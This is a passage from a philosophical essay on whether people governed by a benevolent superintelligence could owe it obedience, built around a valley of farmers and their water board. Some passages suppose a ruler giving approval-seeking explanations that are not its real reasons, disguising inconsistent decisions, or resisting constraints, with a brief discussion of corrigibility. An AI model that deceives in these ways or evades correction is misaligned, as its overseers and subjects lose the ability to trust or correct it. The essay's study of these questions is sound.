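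Westmoreland answers the first objection much as Klosko does, saying that people can live decently without the lecture but not without the basic goods that law provides. He answers the second with a middle position from Dworkin's own earlier book, *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where Dworkin wrote that a constitution can be just enough for people to treat it as settled, and that citizens who take the benefits of living under it must also take the burdens. On this view, a state must be reasonably just, but its people need not resemble a family.

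Anyone who sides with Simmons will reject the first answer, but Dworkin cannot easily do so. If receiving benefits they never sought cannot obligate people, he has to explain how being born into a community they never sought can. His explanation has to be that the community treats them with equal concern, but people can receive that concern without asking for it, just as they can receive the lecture from the truck.

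## Whether people under a nonhuman ruler form such a community

A benevolent superintelligence might show equal concern for everyone it governed, but that would not make its subjects a true community in Dworkin's sense, because his four conditions are about how members of a group regard what they owe one another. Nurses on a hospital ward may care equally well for every patient, and the patients may still owe each other no more than strangers do.

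Patients can, however, show concern for one another by following rules that the hospital wrote. Suppose the ward has to be quiet after ten. Most patients comply because a nurse will complain if they don't, but one woman turns off her radio because the man in the next bed has trouble sleeping. She follows the rule for his sake, although she had no part in making it. People under a nonhuman ruler might likewise follow its laws to look after each other, or they might just do as they are told.

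### Special and personal duties under a supervising ruler

A supervising ruler leaves more decisions to its subjects than the other kinds of ruler do, so Dworkin's theory is most likely to apply there. Under such a ruler, the valley's elected water board still sets each farm's share of the water, though the ruler can annul its decision.

Dworkin's first condition is that the members' duties are special. The board can easily act on such duties. In a dry year it might cut everyone's share to save the farms that would otherwise fail, even though the farmers would not do the same for people in the next valley. But the ruler might annul this decision because the water would save more farms in the next valley. If the ruler did so every time, the farmers would have to live as if only geography connected them, whatever they thought they owed each other.

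An impartial ruler might see nothing wrong with that. Manson answers a similar worry about Dworkin's theory with an argument from Thomas Nagel, who thinks people owe a special kind of justice to those with whom they share a system of coercive law "enacted in the name of those governed by it". The farmers share such a system as long as the board makes their laws. The argument is less helpful if one ruler makes law for the whole planet. Even if that ruler somehow legislated in its subjects' name, they would share its law with all of humanity, so they would owe this justice to everyone and it would hardly be special.

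The second condition is that members owe their duties directly to each other. Dworkin wanted to prevent a community from abandoning some of its people, "like wounded left on the battlefield", for the sake of greater justice overall. Manson thinks Dworkin needed only a weaker condition, that members sometimes put an individual's claims before the group's. A ruler that cared only about the total welfare of the valley could violate even this weaker condition by annulling every decision that helped one unlucky farmer but left the others slightly worse off.

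A less ruthless ruler could also weaken the ties between farmers. A woman whose well has failed can go to the board's meeting and ask her neighbors for help, and they have to answer her. But if the ruler reliably corrects the board's mistakes, she may find it quicker to petition the ruler. Over time, each farmer could have a close relationship with the ruler and hardly any with the others. Their duties could still be personal if they thought of the ruler as enforcing their claims on one another, as Hart's tax inspector enforces the claims of other taxpayers. That would depend on whether a farmer caught pumping too much thought he had wronged his neighbors or only that he was in trouble with the ruler.

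### Whose concern counts

Dworkin's third condition, that the duties express a general concern for the other members, is the hardest to apply because his account of it can support either answer.

Dworkin did not require people to have any particular feelings. According to Manson, he thought a community's practices must be those "that people of the right level of concern would adopt". Suppose the ruler, instead of the county council, decides to send a school bus to the most remote farms, and taxpayers still pay for it. The same children ride the bus at the same expense. If equal concern was the best interpretation of the practice when the council ran it, it seems to be the best one now. Most citizens of a democracy had no part in writing the laws that supposedly express their concern for each other, and Dworkin did not think this prevented them from forming a community.

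On the other hand, he was interpreting what a *group* does. If the ruler would have sent the bus whatever the taxpayers thought, sending it shows that the ruler believes every child matters, but not that the taxpayers, who have only paid their taxes, believe it too. The word "adopt" also suggests that people could have done otherwise.

One way to decide between these readings is to look at what people do in cases the rules don't cover. Suppose the ruler has limited pumping from wells but has said nothing about channels, and a farmer diverts the stream. If his neighbor appeals to the principle behind the limits, and he fills in the channel or disputes her reading of that principle, they are treating the ruler's law as an expression of what they owe each other. If instead everyone waits for the ruler to ban channels, they were probably only obeying the ruler when they followed the law on wells.

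People can make a law their own without writing it, but only if their concern for one another can affect what happens. A very competent ruler could prevent this without meaning to. It would notice the channel within the hour and amend the rule, and do the same with every other gap, so the farmers would rarely have to work out for themselves what they owed each other. They would be living in what Dworkin called a rulebook community, though one with unusually good rules. A supervising ruler avoids this as long as it leaves the gaps for the board to fill.

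### The daughter and her father

Dworkin's last condition is that the concern be equal. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out that equal concern need not mean equal treatment. Manson adds that some members of a true community may have power over others, provided they use it with equal consideration for all. A ruler's power to annul decisions therefore does not by itself violate the condition.

In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin used an example to test how much inequality a true community can contain. In some cultures, parents may choose a daughter's husband but not a son's wife. If people there accept this arrangement because they think women matter less than men, the family is not a true community and the daughter has no associative duty to defer to her father. But if they sincerely believe that women matter equally and that equal concern requires protecting them, and the family is otherwise just,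 Dworkin thought the daughter's duty is genuine, although her freedom may outweigh it. A daughter who married against her father's wishes could be right to do so and still owe him an explanation, and perhaps an apology.

Manson imagines a similar father, who expects his daughter but not his sons to defer to him about marriage. A son who thought this unjust could still respect the father's position if it came from a principle the father believed in and followed consistently, but not if the father had no principle to offer.

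A benevolent ruler can resemble the protective father. Suppose the water board votes to let farmers sell their water rights, and the ruler overturns the vote because it correctly foresees that many of them would sell too cheaply and regret it. The ruler regards all the farmers as equally important and, unlike the father, does not single out one group for protection. If sincere paternalism can create a duty within a family, perhaps it can also create one between the farmers and their ruler.

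But the father's power is part of a practice that his family and the people around them share, and Dworkin's answer depends on what they all believe about women's interests. Here the ruler believes that farmers need protection from their own bargains, and the vote shows that most of the farmers reject that belief. For now, the ruler is more like a foreign marriage broker who overrules the whole family. The farmers might come to accept the belief, as people in many countries accept a ban on selling kidneys, and obeying the ruler's ban would then be one way they protected each other.

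The daughter's apology also makes sense because she and her father are bound to each other in many other ways. A farmer who secretly sold his water might owe his neighbors an apology, but he would have no such relationship to repair with the ruler unless a superintelligence could itself be a member of the community.

Manson discusses an objection from Leslie Green, who doubts that obedience is part of most associative relationships. Siblings and friends do not generally obey one another, and children obey their parents only because they cannot yet judge their own interests well. Manson replies that adults also lack the knowledge to judge many public questions, so people who care about each other will defer to experts when the experts agree. A superintelligence would strengthen this reply, because it might understand the valley's water better than any parent understands what is good for a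 child.

Manson admits, however, that even a child knows her own tastes better than her parents do, and that families often settle matters of taste by taking turns or voting. Whether to sell one's water and retire to the coast is partly such a matter. Parental authority is also temporary, since good parents try to raise children who can do without it. Subjects would never outgrow the authority of a ruler that always knew better.

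### Coordinating and providing rulers

A coordinating ruler sets the limits itself, so the farmers lose the meetings at which they argued about what they owed each other, though they can still argue over a fence. A farmer can also keep to his limit for the sake of the family downstream, and his restraint does help them, since the river lasts only because the farmers hold back. The subjects of a coordinating ruler could therefore meet all four conditions. But the river would last just as well if the farmers were indifferent to one another and only feared fines, and sharing a ruler would not be enough to unite them. Brewer-Davis doubts that two bitterly opposed ethnic groups form an association, perhaps even when they share a government.

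A ruler that provides for people removes many of their occasions to look after each other. When a well fails, the ruler's machines deliver water before the neighbors hear about it. People in the valley could still be a close community. They would still have families, and they might sing in choirs and go to each other's funerals. But they would owe it to one another to follow the ruler's instructions about which crops to plant only if someone was worse off when a farmer ignored them. Obedience could express concern for others only where people can still hurt or help each other, such as under laws on noise at night or child custody.

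### Like cases and hidden principles

A law can serve as common ground for its subjects only if they can find the principles behind it. Suppose two growers, Ortiz and Bell, each have forty acres of pear trees and lose a well in April. The board gives them both permits to drill a new one. The ruler annuls Bell's permit but not Ortiz's, without saying why.

There may be a good reason. Bell's land is closer to the sea, and a new well there would draw salt into other people's water. If the farmers can work out that nobody may use water in a way that spoils it for others, Bell can accept the decision without thinking that she matters less than Ortiz. The farmers can also apply this principle to cases the ruler never decided. A man with an old well near the shore can see that he ought to close it, and his neighbors can ask him to.

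If Bell and her neighbors cannot find any principle behind the decisions, Bell doesn't know whether the law shows equal concern for her. Her neighbors have no principle to appeal to against the man with the old well, because they know only that one permit stood and another did not. Nor does anyone have a principle to apply to a new case. They can obey each decision, but they cannot treat the decisions as expressing anything they owe each other.

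The ruler might still be consistent. Its decisions could follow from a principle, involving four thousand features of soil and weather, that no human could state. The law would then have integrity in one sense, since a single coherent set of principles lay behind it. But Dworkin wanted each citizen to identify those principles for himself. The annulment would look the same to Bell as a checkerboard law that gave permits only to growers born in odd-numbered years.

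Dworkin compared judges to people who take turns writing the chapters of a novel and try to make it read like the work of one author. A superintelligence that made all the law would be one author, so it could easily be consistent. But Waldron thinks that integrity matters because people disagree about justice and their law contains the decisions of more than one side. People who win a political fight accept that the principle behind their victory applies to everyone, and they continue to honor the principles their opponents established in earlier victories. This allows the losers to see themselves as members of the same community.

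If a ruler had made every decision itself, consistency would not reconcile anyone in this way. If it also discarded the existing law, it would resemble the kind of faction Waldron warns about, which governs as though its opponents had never achieved anything. A supervising ruler could preserve what Waldron values by leaving in place the rules that different majorities on the water board have made over the years, including some it considers mistaken.

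### Lazar on publicity

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that power is justified only if it is used for good ends, by those who have the right to it, and within proper limits and procedures. He adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine whether the powerful are meeting these standards. In his view, the powerful need not explain every decision to everyone, but they must be able to provide an explanation if people call for one. That explanation may cover a whole system of decisions rather than a single case.

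Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint a thousand special constables to punish littering. A computer chooses them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders a passerby to pick up some litter that someone else dropped. The town really has chosen this constable, but the passerby cannot find that out. He thinks the town has therefore failed to give the constables any authority.

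A nonhuman ruler would fail Lazar's standards even if it were completely open, because he thinks the right to exercise power comes from authorization by the people subject to it. But his argument for publicity depends only partly on authorization. He also holds that social relations consist partly in how people understand them, so people who cannot tell whether someone powerful is treating them as equals do not have an equal relationship with that person.

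This is too strong if it means that equal treatment must be visible. Parents whose sealed will divides their estate equally have treated their children equally, even before the children learn what it says. It is more plausible as a claim about relationships, which is what Dworkin's theory needs. If Bell cannot tell whether the law on wells treats her as Ortiz's equal, the two of them cannot regard upholding it as a way of treating each other as equals.

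Lazar describes tests that might help her. One test changes only a feature of the case that shouldn't matter, such as race, to see whether the decision changes. Another checks whether a trivial change in the data would reverse the decision. If the ruler allowed such tests, Bell might learn that her permit would have stood two miles inland and that her family name made no difference. She could work out much of the principle about salt without understanding anything about how the ruler thinks.

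### Danaher's argument and its critics

John Danaher made the best-known argument that opaque algorithms threaten a government's right to rule, in a 2016 article on what he called algocracy, or rule by algorithm. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, breaks it down into six steps:

1. Algocracy involves algorithms.
2. Algorithms are opaque.
3. Opacity prevents people from understanding decisions and from taking an informed part in them.
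4. Without such understanding and participation, a government's decisions cannot be legitimate.
5. Therefore, opacity undermines legitimacy.
6. Therefore, algocracy undermines legitimacy.

The second step needs qualification when the algorithm is a superintelligence. Chomanski distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, people's lack of technical skill, and methods that no human can follow. A ruler could end its own secrecy. It could also choose laws that people understand over more accurate ones that they don't, for example by banning all new wells within two miles of the sea instead of calculating the salt risk for each field. The ban would stop a few harmless wells, but every farmer would know the law and could guess the reason for it.

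Chomanski himself questions the fourth step. He thinks that understanding and legitimacy both come in degrees. A lack of understanding is therefore a reason to think a decision is less legitimate, but not proof that it has no legitimacy, and a government may be able to answer the objection.

People can also be unable to understand a decision in practice even if they could understand it in principle. Chomanski imagines a city whose charter requires a public consultation before any change in the law. The council holds the meeting in a place that people can reach only by helicopter. Anyone may attend, but the council can hardly claim to have consulted the public. Learning enough to follow a complicated algorithm is also expensive, and governments often use such systems to assess the poor, who are least able to afford it. Most voters also have little reason to make the effort, since one vote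 is so unlikely to change anything. If a ruler published a million pages of reasoning about the valley's wells, anyone would be free to read them, but few people could do so in practice. The tests that Lazar suggests would not fully solve this problem because, as Chomanski points out, people need some technical skill to know whether to trust the results.

After making this case against opaque government, Chomanski argues that people should often accept it anyway. He describes a Queen Oona who judges criminal trials. Ideally she would weigh the evidence carefully and explain her verdicts accurately, but she is harsher when she is hungry or when her polo team has unexpectedly lost. Real judges may be little better. Chomanski cites evidence that juvenile court judges give harsher sentences after the local football team unexpectedly loses. Oona then starts consulting a sage, who never explains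 her opinions but makes the verdicts more accurate. Later, independent auditors find that the sage would be even more accurate without Oona, so Oona defers to the sage whenever the two disagree. Chomanski thinks each change is an improvement, even though defendants can no longer learn the reasons for some verdicts.

The example is persuasive about verdicts because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and the auditors can check the sage's verdict against that fact. They could not check a decision about whether pear growers deserve more water than people with large families. Accuracy also matters to a defendant even if she has no relationship with anyone else in the kingdom. Dworkin asked whether the law gives people principles they can use in dealing with one another, and making the sage more accurate does not provide them.

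Volkov, in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), objects to Danaher's argument on different grounds. Volkov argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate because it leads to violations of obligations and of the public's rights, not by itself. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these constraints in the way human officials are. If so, the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments.

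An associative theory can supply such an argument. An opaque ruler leaves its subjects without the principles on which to base claims against each other, even if its opacity wrongs nobody. Similarly, a flood that washes away the boundary stones between two farms violates nobody's rights, but afterwards neither farmer can tell when he is trespassing.

### Explanations that are not the real reasons

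A ruler could respond to all this by explaining each decision. A superintelligence could easily write explanations that farmers understood and found fair, but those explanations might not be true.

The risk would be greater if the ruler's training had taught it to seek people's approval and they approved whenever its reasons sounded fair. Its reasons might then sound fairer without its decisions becoming so.

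Perhaps the farmers don't need the real reasons, since people seem to manage without them in human courts. Chomanski cites a review of research on sentencing and bail, which found that judges' stated reasons are a poor guide to what influences them. In one study, judges said they had considered many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their bail decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. He takes this to show that critics compare opaque machines with an idealized human judge.

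A judge's stated reasons are useful even when they are not why he decided as he did, because a lawyer can quote them to the next judge. An interpreter using Dworkin's method also looks for principles that fit and justify the decisions, not for the thoughts of whoever made them. If the ruler says that it annulled Bell's permit because of the salt, and its later decisions all fit that explanation, the farmers can rely on the explanation and apply it to wells the ruler has never considered.

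This works only as long as the ruler sticks to its explanation. If it has other reasons, they will eventually favor a decision that the announced principle forbids. If it follows the principle anyway, the principle has become one of its real reasons. If it breaks the principle, the farmers may not be able to tell, because a superintelligence could always invent a refinement that made the latest decision look consistent with the previous two hundred. They would learn more by asking the ruler to state its principles in advance and then watching what it did when a principle was inconvenient.

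A false explanation weakens the ruler's claims more than it weakens the farmers' claims on each other. Suppose the ruler says it annulled Bell's permit because of salt, but really did so because it considers her family less important. It then lacks equal concern for her. Her neighbors still treat her as an equal if they uphold the decision because they believe a well near the shore would spoil other people's water, since they would say the same to anyone. They would stop treating her as an equal if they noticed that every annulled permit belonged to a family like hers and kept enforcing the decisions anyway.

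True explanations may also matter because they let people understand how they are living. Lazar compares two people who make the same successful choices. One understands why the choices are right, while the other follows a horoscope and has been lucky. Lazar thinks the second is less self-determining. The farmers' success would not be due to luck, since the ruler is competent, but if they had only its invented reasons, they would not understand their own laws much better than the horoscope follower understands his choices.

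### Identification, self-government and exit

Horton requires people to identify with their polity and see its government as acting in their name, though he doesn't require equal concern or integrity. People could still meet his requirement under a supervising ruler. A farmer might be ashamed of how the water board had treated migrant workers, much as citizens are ashamed of their governments now. If the ruler annulled a decision that she and her neighbors had made, she would have less reason to be ashamed of the annulment. Under a coordinating ruler, she would have less reason to be ashamed of any of the law.

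Manson, drawing on Michael Hardimon, adds that to identify with a role, people must regard its norms as giving them reasons to act. If Manson is right that citizens can stop doing this more easily than sons and daughters can, people who remembered life before the ruler could presumably stop more easily still. Their grandchildren might identify with its government as readily as anyone identifies with a state today, although Horton says he would not want to rely on his argument for societies radically unlike modern ones. A ruler that provided for people would also compete with the polity to supply the security that, for Horton, makes a polity worth having.

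On Scheffler's view, membership could still be valuable for its own sake. But if part of that value comes from people governing themselves together, a ruler's veto could reduce it even if the ruler hardly ever used it. Board members who knew what the ruler would annul would stop proposing it. After thirty years without an annulment, the farmers might think they governed themselves, although nobody had proposed anything the ruler would dislike. A veto with narrow, published limits would do less harm, because the board could decide everything else without guessing the ruler's opinion. A common history, which might also make membership valuable, could survive under any of the three kinds of ruler.

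Gilbert's theory is the easiest to apply, because it requires a joint commitment only among the people who are to have the obligations, and the ruler doesn't have to be a party to it. The farmers could be jointly committed to keeping within the limits that the ruler announces, just as two people can be jointly committed to following the route on a map. Gilbert also thinks that such commitments can exist under coercion, so the farmers could have one even if nobody chose the ruler. But a thousand farmers who each decide separately to obey have not made a joint commitment. They would need to let one another know that they were ready to make one, and they might have no way to do this if the ruler dealt with each of them privately. Even if they did make one, the resulting obligations might not be moral duties, an objection that Horton raises to Gilbert's obligations in general.

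Renzo thinks people are members of a community only if they could have stepped out of their role had they wanted to. His theory appears to give the opposite result, because nobody can escape a ruler of the whole planet, but it still allows people to be members of a local community they could leave. A farmer might be free to sell up and move from her valley to a fishing town where an elected harbor board makes the local rules. If she stays and comes to endorse her place in the valley, she can be a member of it in Renzo's sense and owe her neighbors obedience to their water board's rules. The same ruler would govern her in either place, so her decision to stay cannot make her a member of a community that consists simply of the ruler's subjects.

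## Whether a superintelligence could be a fellow member or participant

So far the ruler has been, by definition, outside its subjects' community. Suppose instead that it runs on computers in the town, cooled with water from the same aquifer the households use. The ruler sets a monthly limit on its own water use by the formula it applies to everyone else, and it keeps to that limit even though its computers must then run slowly on hot afternoons. The ruler now seems more like a neighbor. If it is one, a household that pumps too much may be unfair to the ruler as well as to the other households.

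### Restraint, cost and grievance

The ruler would have a claim of its own under the fair-play principle only if it submitted to a rule, lost something by doing so, and could be wronged by free riding.

Conduct might be enough to show submission, but a few months of keeping to a limit would not. Unlike a household, the ruler can change the formula whenever its building needs more water, so keeping to the limit only until then would show little submission. The building's limit would have to hold even when the ruler had a reason to break it.

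The same difficulty arises in research on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers how a superintelligence could come to accept constraints that it was able to overcome. It might value accepting them, but this requires that someone has already solved the problem of giving an AI the right values. Its designers might build constraints that no amount of intelligence could get around, but nobody has shown how. He also suggests it might reason its way to accepting constraints, because it could govern better if people trusted it. A ruler that kept to its limit for this last reason would resemble a household that saves water to avoid a fine. The household still gives up its $30 a month, so a calculating motive need not disqualify the ruler as a participant either.

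It is less clear that the ruler gives up anything. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) distinguish needs that concern a being's welfare, such as relief from pain, from needs that come only from having a goal, such as an AI's need for electricity or data. They assume that current and near-future AI systems are not conscious and so have no welfare to protect. If the ruler is like this, a delay sets back its goals without making its life worse.

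Perhaps a setback to the ruler's goals is enough of a sacrifice, but if its only goal is the good of the townspeople, they are the ones who lose when its computers slow down, for example because a flood warning comes an hour late. The more purely benevolent the ruler is, the less it has of its own to sacrifice. A ruler with a project of its own as well, such as composing music that nobody else would hear, could give up something for its neighbors. On Finley's view of artificial agents, even that sacrifice would count only if the project affected someone's well-being.

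Rawls's 1964 conditions are easier to meet, since they require either a sacrifice or some restriction of liberty. The building's limit leaves the ruler with fewer options whether or not it feels anything. But a chess program also has fewer options after it loses its queen, so having fewer options may not be enough to count as a restriction of liberty. Hart's argument from equal freedom was about adults capable of choice, and philosophers dispute whether an unconscious being can choose in the relevant sense.

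The clearest requirement for being wronged is having interests. Suppose a neighbor puts a timer on his sprinkler to turn it off in the evening. A household that waters its lawn then takes advantage of the neighbor, not the timer. Similarly, if a company owns the ruler's computers and pays for the lost hours, the company has the complaint. Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI "layered" because a provider usually stands behind the system a person deals with. The ruler would have a complaint of its own only if it had interests of its own.

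Courts have sometimes treated the ability to bear duties as the test of who can have rights. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) describes litigation on behalf of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. The courts acknowledged the animals' intelligence but refused to recognize them as legal persons, reasoning that rights presuppose reciprocal duties. Critics replied that infants and people in comas are persons even though they have no duties. A superintelligence, by contrast, might be able to carry out every duty perfectly but have no interests that others could harm. Its good conduct would then give people reason to rely on it, but would not show that they owed it anything.

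### Hume's weaker creatures

Even a superintelligence with interests might be too powerful for humans to stand in relations of justice with it. Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagines a rational species living among us that is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but we would be under no restraint of justice toward them, and they could own nothing, since we could take whatever we liked. He thinks society requires some degree of equality, and our relationship with them would involve only "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

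Hume thought this was plainly our situation with animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves equally superior to the native peoples of America, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests he thought they were mistaken. He also said that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, though women could commonly win a share of men's rights. These examples give us reason to be cautious about the whole argument, because the strong benefit from deciding that others are too weak to be owed justice.

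If a superintelligence ruled, humans would take the place of Hume's weaker creatures. A benevolent ruler would treat them gently, which is all Hume thinks it would owe them. They would keep their farms and houses only as long as it allowed. Hume does not discuss what the weaker creatures owe in return. But if justice requires a society between the two sides, they can hardly owe obedience as a matter of justice, and they would obey because they had no choice.

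Two other cases in the essay support the same conclusion. Hume thinks that nobody would have invented justice if nature had given everyone more than they could want, and a ruler that provides for its subjects comes close to creating that abundance. He also thinks that humans would be incapable of justice if each could survive and reproduce alone and had no dealings with the others. A superintelligence that repaired its own machines and generated its own power would have dealings with humans, but it might need them as little as those solitary humans need one another.

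*Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes the weak creatures in social-sounding terms such as command, possession and tenure. He nevertheless confines true society to rough equals whose interests help to determine its conventions. Humans would not become members of such a society merely because a benevolent ruler made its rules with their interests in mind. Those interests would shape the ruler's conventions only because the ruler cared about them, much as a shepherd plans around what is good for his sheep. On Hume's account that is kindness, which he distinguishes from justice.

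Rawls adopted much of this analysis in describing what he called the circumstances of justice, the normal conditions that make human cooperation possible and necessary. These include moderate scarcity, conflicting aims, and a rough equality of powers, or at least the absence of anyone able to dominate all the rest. One could read this last condition as determining whether people owe one another justice at all, or only whether principles of justice are practically useful to them.

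Hume thinks justice comes entirely from its usefulness, so if inequality of power makes a rule of justice useless, the rule binds nobody. Rawls could say that it still binds. In 1963 he wrote that we owe justice to those who are capable of a sense of justice, which does not depend on whether they can retaliate. His view is easier to accept if we imagine a bedridden man who owns a well. His only neighbor takes water from it every night, knowing that he can never find out or stop her, though she leaves him plenty to drink and is always kind to him. Hume would have to say that she has done nothing wrong, since she has treated him gently, but she has taken what was his. If that is unjust, inequality of power makes justice hard to enforce but does not abolish it. A superintelligence could then owe humans justice however weak they were, and they could owe it justice if it had a sense of justice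 and something to lose.

*The Limits of Reciprocity* (Schmidtz 2012) quotes a related objection from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. If people owe justice only to those who contribute to a cooperative scheme, they cannot ask whether the choice of scheme was just, although that choice determines who is able to contribute. For example, an economy that runs on written contracts excludes people who can't read, though they could contribute to a village that farms by hand. If a superintelligence chose the scheme for everyone and gave all the work to machines, its subjects would have nothing to contribute. On the view Buchanan criticizes, they would then have no claims of justice against it, even though its choice had excluded them.

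Buchanan's objection is strong against the idea that all justice depends on reciprocity. It does not defeat the fair-play principle, which explains only one kind of duty, so a person can fall outside it and still have other claims. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* (2011) also defends a gentler view of reciprocity, on which duties of reciprocity depend on the compliance of those who are able to reciprocate, because the point of these duties is a relationship in which people recognize one another as equals. Someone who cannot contribute is not failing to recognize others as equals, and so remains within the scope of justice. On this view, humans with nothing to offer a superintelligence would keep their claims. But if a ruler could easily limit its own building's water use and exempted the building anyway, it would fail to treat the households as equals, and they would owe it no restraint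 in return.

### Oxen as fellow citizens

Membership might be possible despite much greater inequality than Hume allowed. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, argue that domesticated animals should be our fellow citizens. They give the example of Bill and Lou, two oxen who plowed fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg and Bill refused to work with a new partner, the college decided to turn both into hamburgers for its cafeteria. A sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college declined because the oxen would keep consuming resources without doing any work.

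Kymlicka and Donaldson think the oxen were already members of the college community in every relevant sense. They had cooperated with people, paid attention to them and bonded with them. Humans brought domesticated animals into society as a caste of servants and left them dependent. When people have done this to other humans, justice has required making them full members, and the same reasoning applies to animals.

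A fellow citizen must be capable of trust, communication and cooperation, and able to live close to others, which rules out spitting cobras and blue whales. But a citizen does not have to understand laws. Kymlicka and Donaldson point to United Nations conventions that treat young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities as participants in society. They also think animal citizens have duties. Dogs have to learn not to bite, and sheep might contribute by grazing around solar panels. Such norms are legitimate only if they allow all members, including animals, to flourish.

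If the argument for counting oxen as members is right, neither a difference of species nor a huge gap in intelligence excludes membership. A superintelligence would also communicate with humans far better than an ox does. But the argument depends partly on the oxen being sentient and on humans having made them dependent, and neither has to be true of a superintelligence. The argument applies more directly to the ruler's subjects. If a superintelligence took over the supply of food and water and left people unable to manage without it, it would owe them full membership in the society it had created. That obligation would give it a reason to change how it ruled, but would not by itself give anyone a reason to obey it.

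Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, accepts that societies should include animals but doubts that animals can be equal citizens. He holds that citizens are political equals because they make the law together. Holding office and deliberating with strangers require knowledge that oxen, unlike humans, cannot acquire. Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Political Animals* describes sanctuaries where rescued animals help to shape a shared life. People there watch how the animals use the land and respond by digging a larger pond or building more shelters from the heat. One might cite these sanctuaries in reply to Bauböck, but he notes that human legislatures would still make the laws that determine what such a community may decide. People under a supervising ruler could be in the same position. Their water board, for example, might get almost any pond it wanted but have no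 say over who held final authority.

Donaldson and Kymlicka also describe a looser relationship. In their city of Kingston, Ontario, people share land with coyotes and beavers but do not form a society with them. Donaldson and Kymlicka call such inhabitants denizens, who may use the place but must leave one another alone and help to keep it livable. This may be a better model for humans and a superintelligence that both need land and electricity. If the superintelligence had interests, people might wrong it by cutting its power cables, but they would have no duty to obey it, just as Kingston's residents have no duty to obey the coyotes. The model is less attractive for people who live permanently under the ruler's laws because, as Bauböck observes, keeping humans as denizens with no path to citizenship has come to seem wrong.

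### Roles, concern and commitment

A government can make an AI a citizen by decree. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to the humanoid robot Sophia in 2017, which Chesterman regards as a publicity stunt. Associative theories require more than official status, because they derive duties from the relationships people actually have.

Earp and colleagues ask which human relationships an AI could take part in. In their model, people expect different relationships to provide different combinations of care, fair exchange, leadership and sex. A math tutoring chatbot can properly refuse to discuss a user's loneliness, but a chatbot meant to support people's mental health should not. The model describes what people expect but does not show that they are right to expect it.

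An AI can perform most of the duties of a role, such as explaining fractions or settling a dispute about a fence, just by acting in the right way. Reciprocity is harder, because people could owe a fellow member help only if help could do it some good. Earp and colleagues doubt that a user can benefit a present-day AI at all. They think the real exchange is between the user and the company, even when the AI acts as if it wanted a favor in return.

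Concern might seem to require feelings. Earp and colleagues define care as being motivated by another person's well-being for its own sake. They distinguish it from helpful behavior, which a nurse may provide only while being paid. They think an AI's helpfulness is similarly conditional because its provider can change it. After an update to the companion app Replika, for example, the companions stopped returning users' sexual advances, which distressed some users.

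This is a good reason to doubt the concern of a product that a company can alter overnight, but a much weaker reason to doubt that of a superintelligence nobody can reprogram. People do not choose the causes of their concern either, and a mother's love for her baby is no less real because evolution helps to explain it. It matters more whether the concern persists when it requires sacrifice or is inconvenient, and long experience could provide evidence of that. Dworkin required even less, since he looked for concern in a community's practices rather than its members' feelings. Horton's theory is harder to satisfy, because an unconscious ruler presumably cannot identify with a polity if doing so includes being proud or ashamed of it.

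On Gilbert's theory, the ruler would have to be jointly committed with its subjects, as two people out on a walk together are. Earp and colleagues suggest why this may be difficult when they distinguish their own account, which explains relationships by the good they do, from the point of view of participants who acknowledge rights and duties toward each other. They think present-day AI systems can only simulate that acknowledgment. A superintelligence might do more. Its conduct could establish that it acknowledges a claim if this means reliably treating another's complaint as a reason to act, but if it means feeling answerable to someone, only a conscious being could do it. Gilbert's emphasis on openly expressing readiness to act together seems to favor the first, less demanding reading.

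Earp and colleagues also consider AI as a follower and as a leader. A good follower carries out reasonable instructions without fuss, and an AI can do this tirelessly. A good follower also refuses to harm civilians and takes responsibility for refusing. Designers can program an AI to refuse certain orders, but it is much more doubtful that the AI can be morally responsible for what it does. A good leader exercises sound judgment and takes responsibility for hard decisions. If authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, an AI without that capacity is like a little girl giving orders to her older siblings, who may play along but are not obligated by what she says.

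They leave open whether an AI could have real authority, but they expect that people may come to treat it as having some. Students with an excellent AI teacher might feel obligated to hand in their homework because the teacher told them to, and not only because the school put it in charge. Simmons's example of the housewife shows that people can feel obligated when they are not.

The comparison with the little girl doesn't settle the matter. If her parents left her in charge of the cookies for an afternoon, her brothers and sisters would have a reason to do as she said. Drivers likewise ought to stop at a traffic light, even though a light can't be responsible for anything. In both cases, someone else with authority backs the command. An AI that could not answer for its decisions might therefore hold a position that people had given it, but it is harder to see how it could have authority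 if nobody had appointed it.

### A member who rules

Membership would not by itself entitle a superintelligence to govern. Neighbors owe each other help and consideration, but living in a town doesn't entitle any of them to set the others' taxes. The mayor's authority to do that comes from his office.

Rost argues that existing theories cannot easily give a superintelligence a right to rule because they assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rawls wanted citizens to be able to assess the justifications for political power. Raz's account of authority requires subjects to be able to judge whether an authority's directions have served them well. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if anyone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. People can control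 this capacity only if they can recognize and contest arbitrary decisions.

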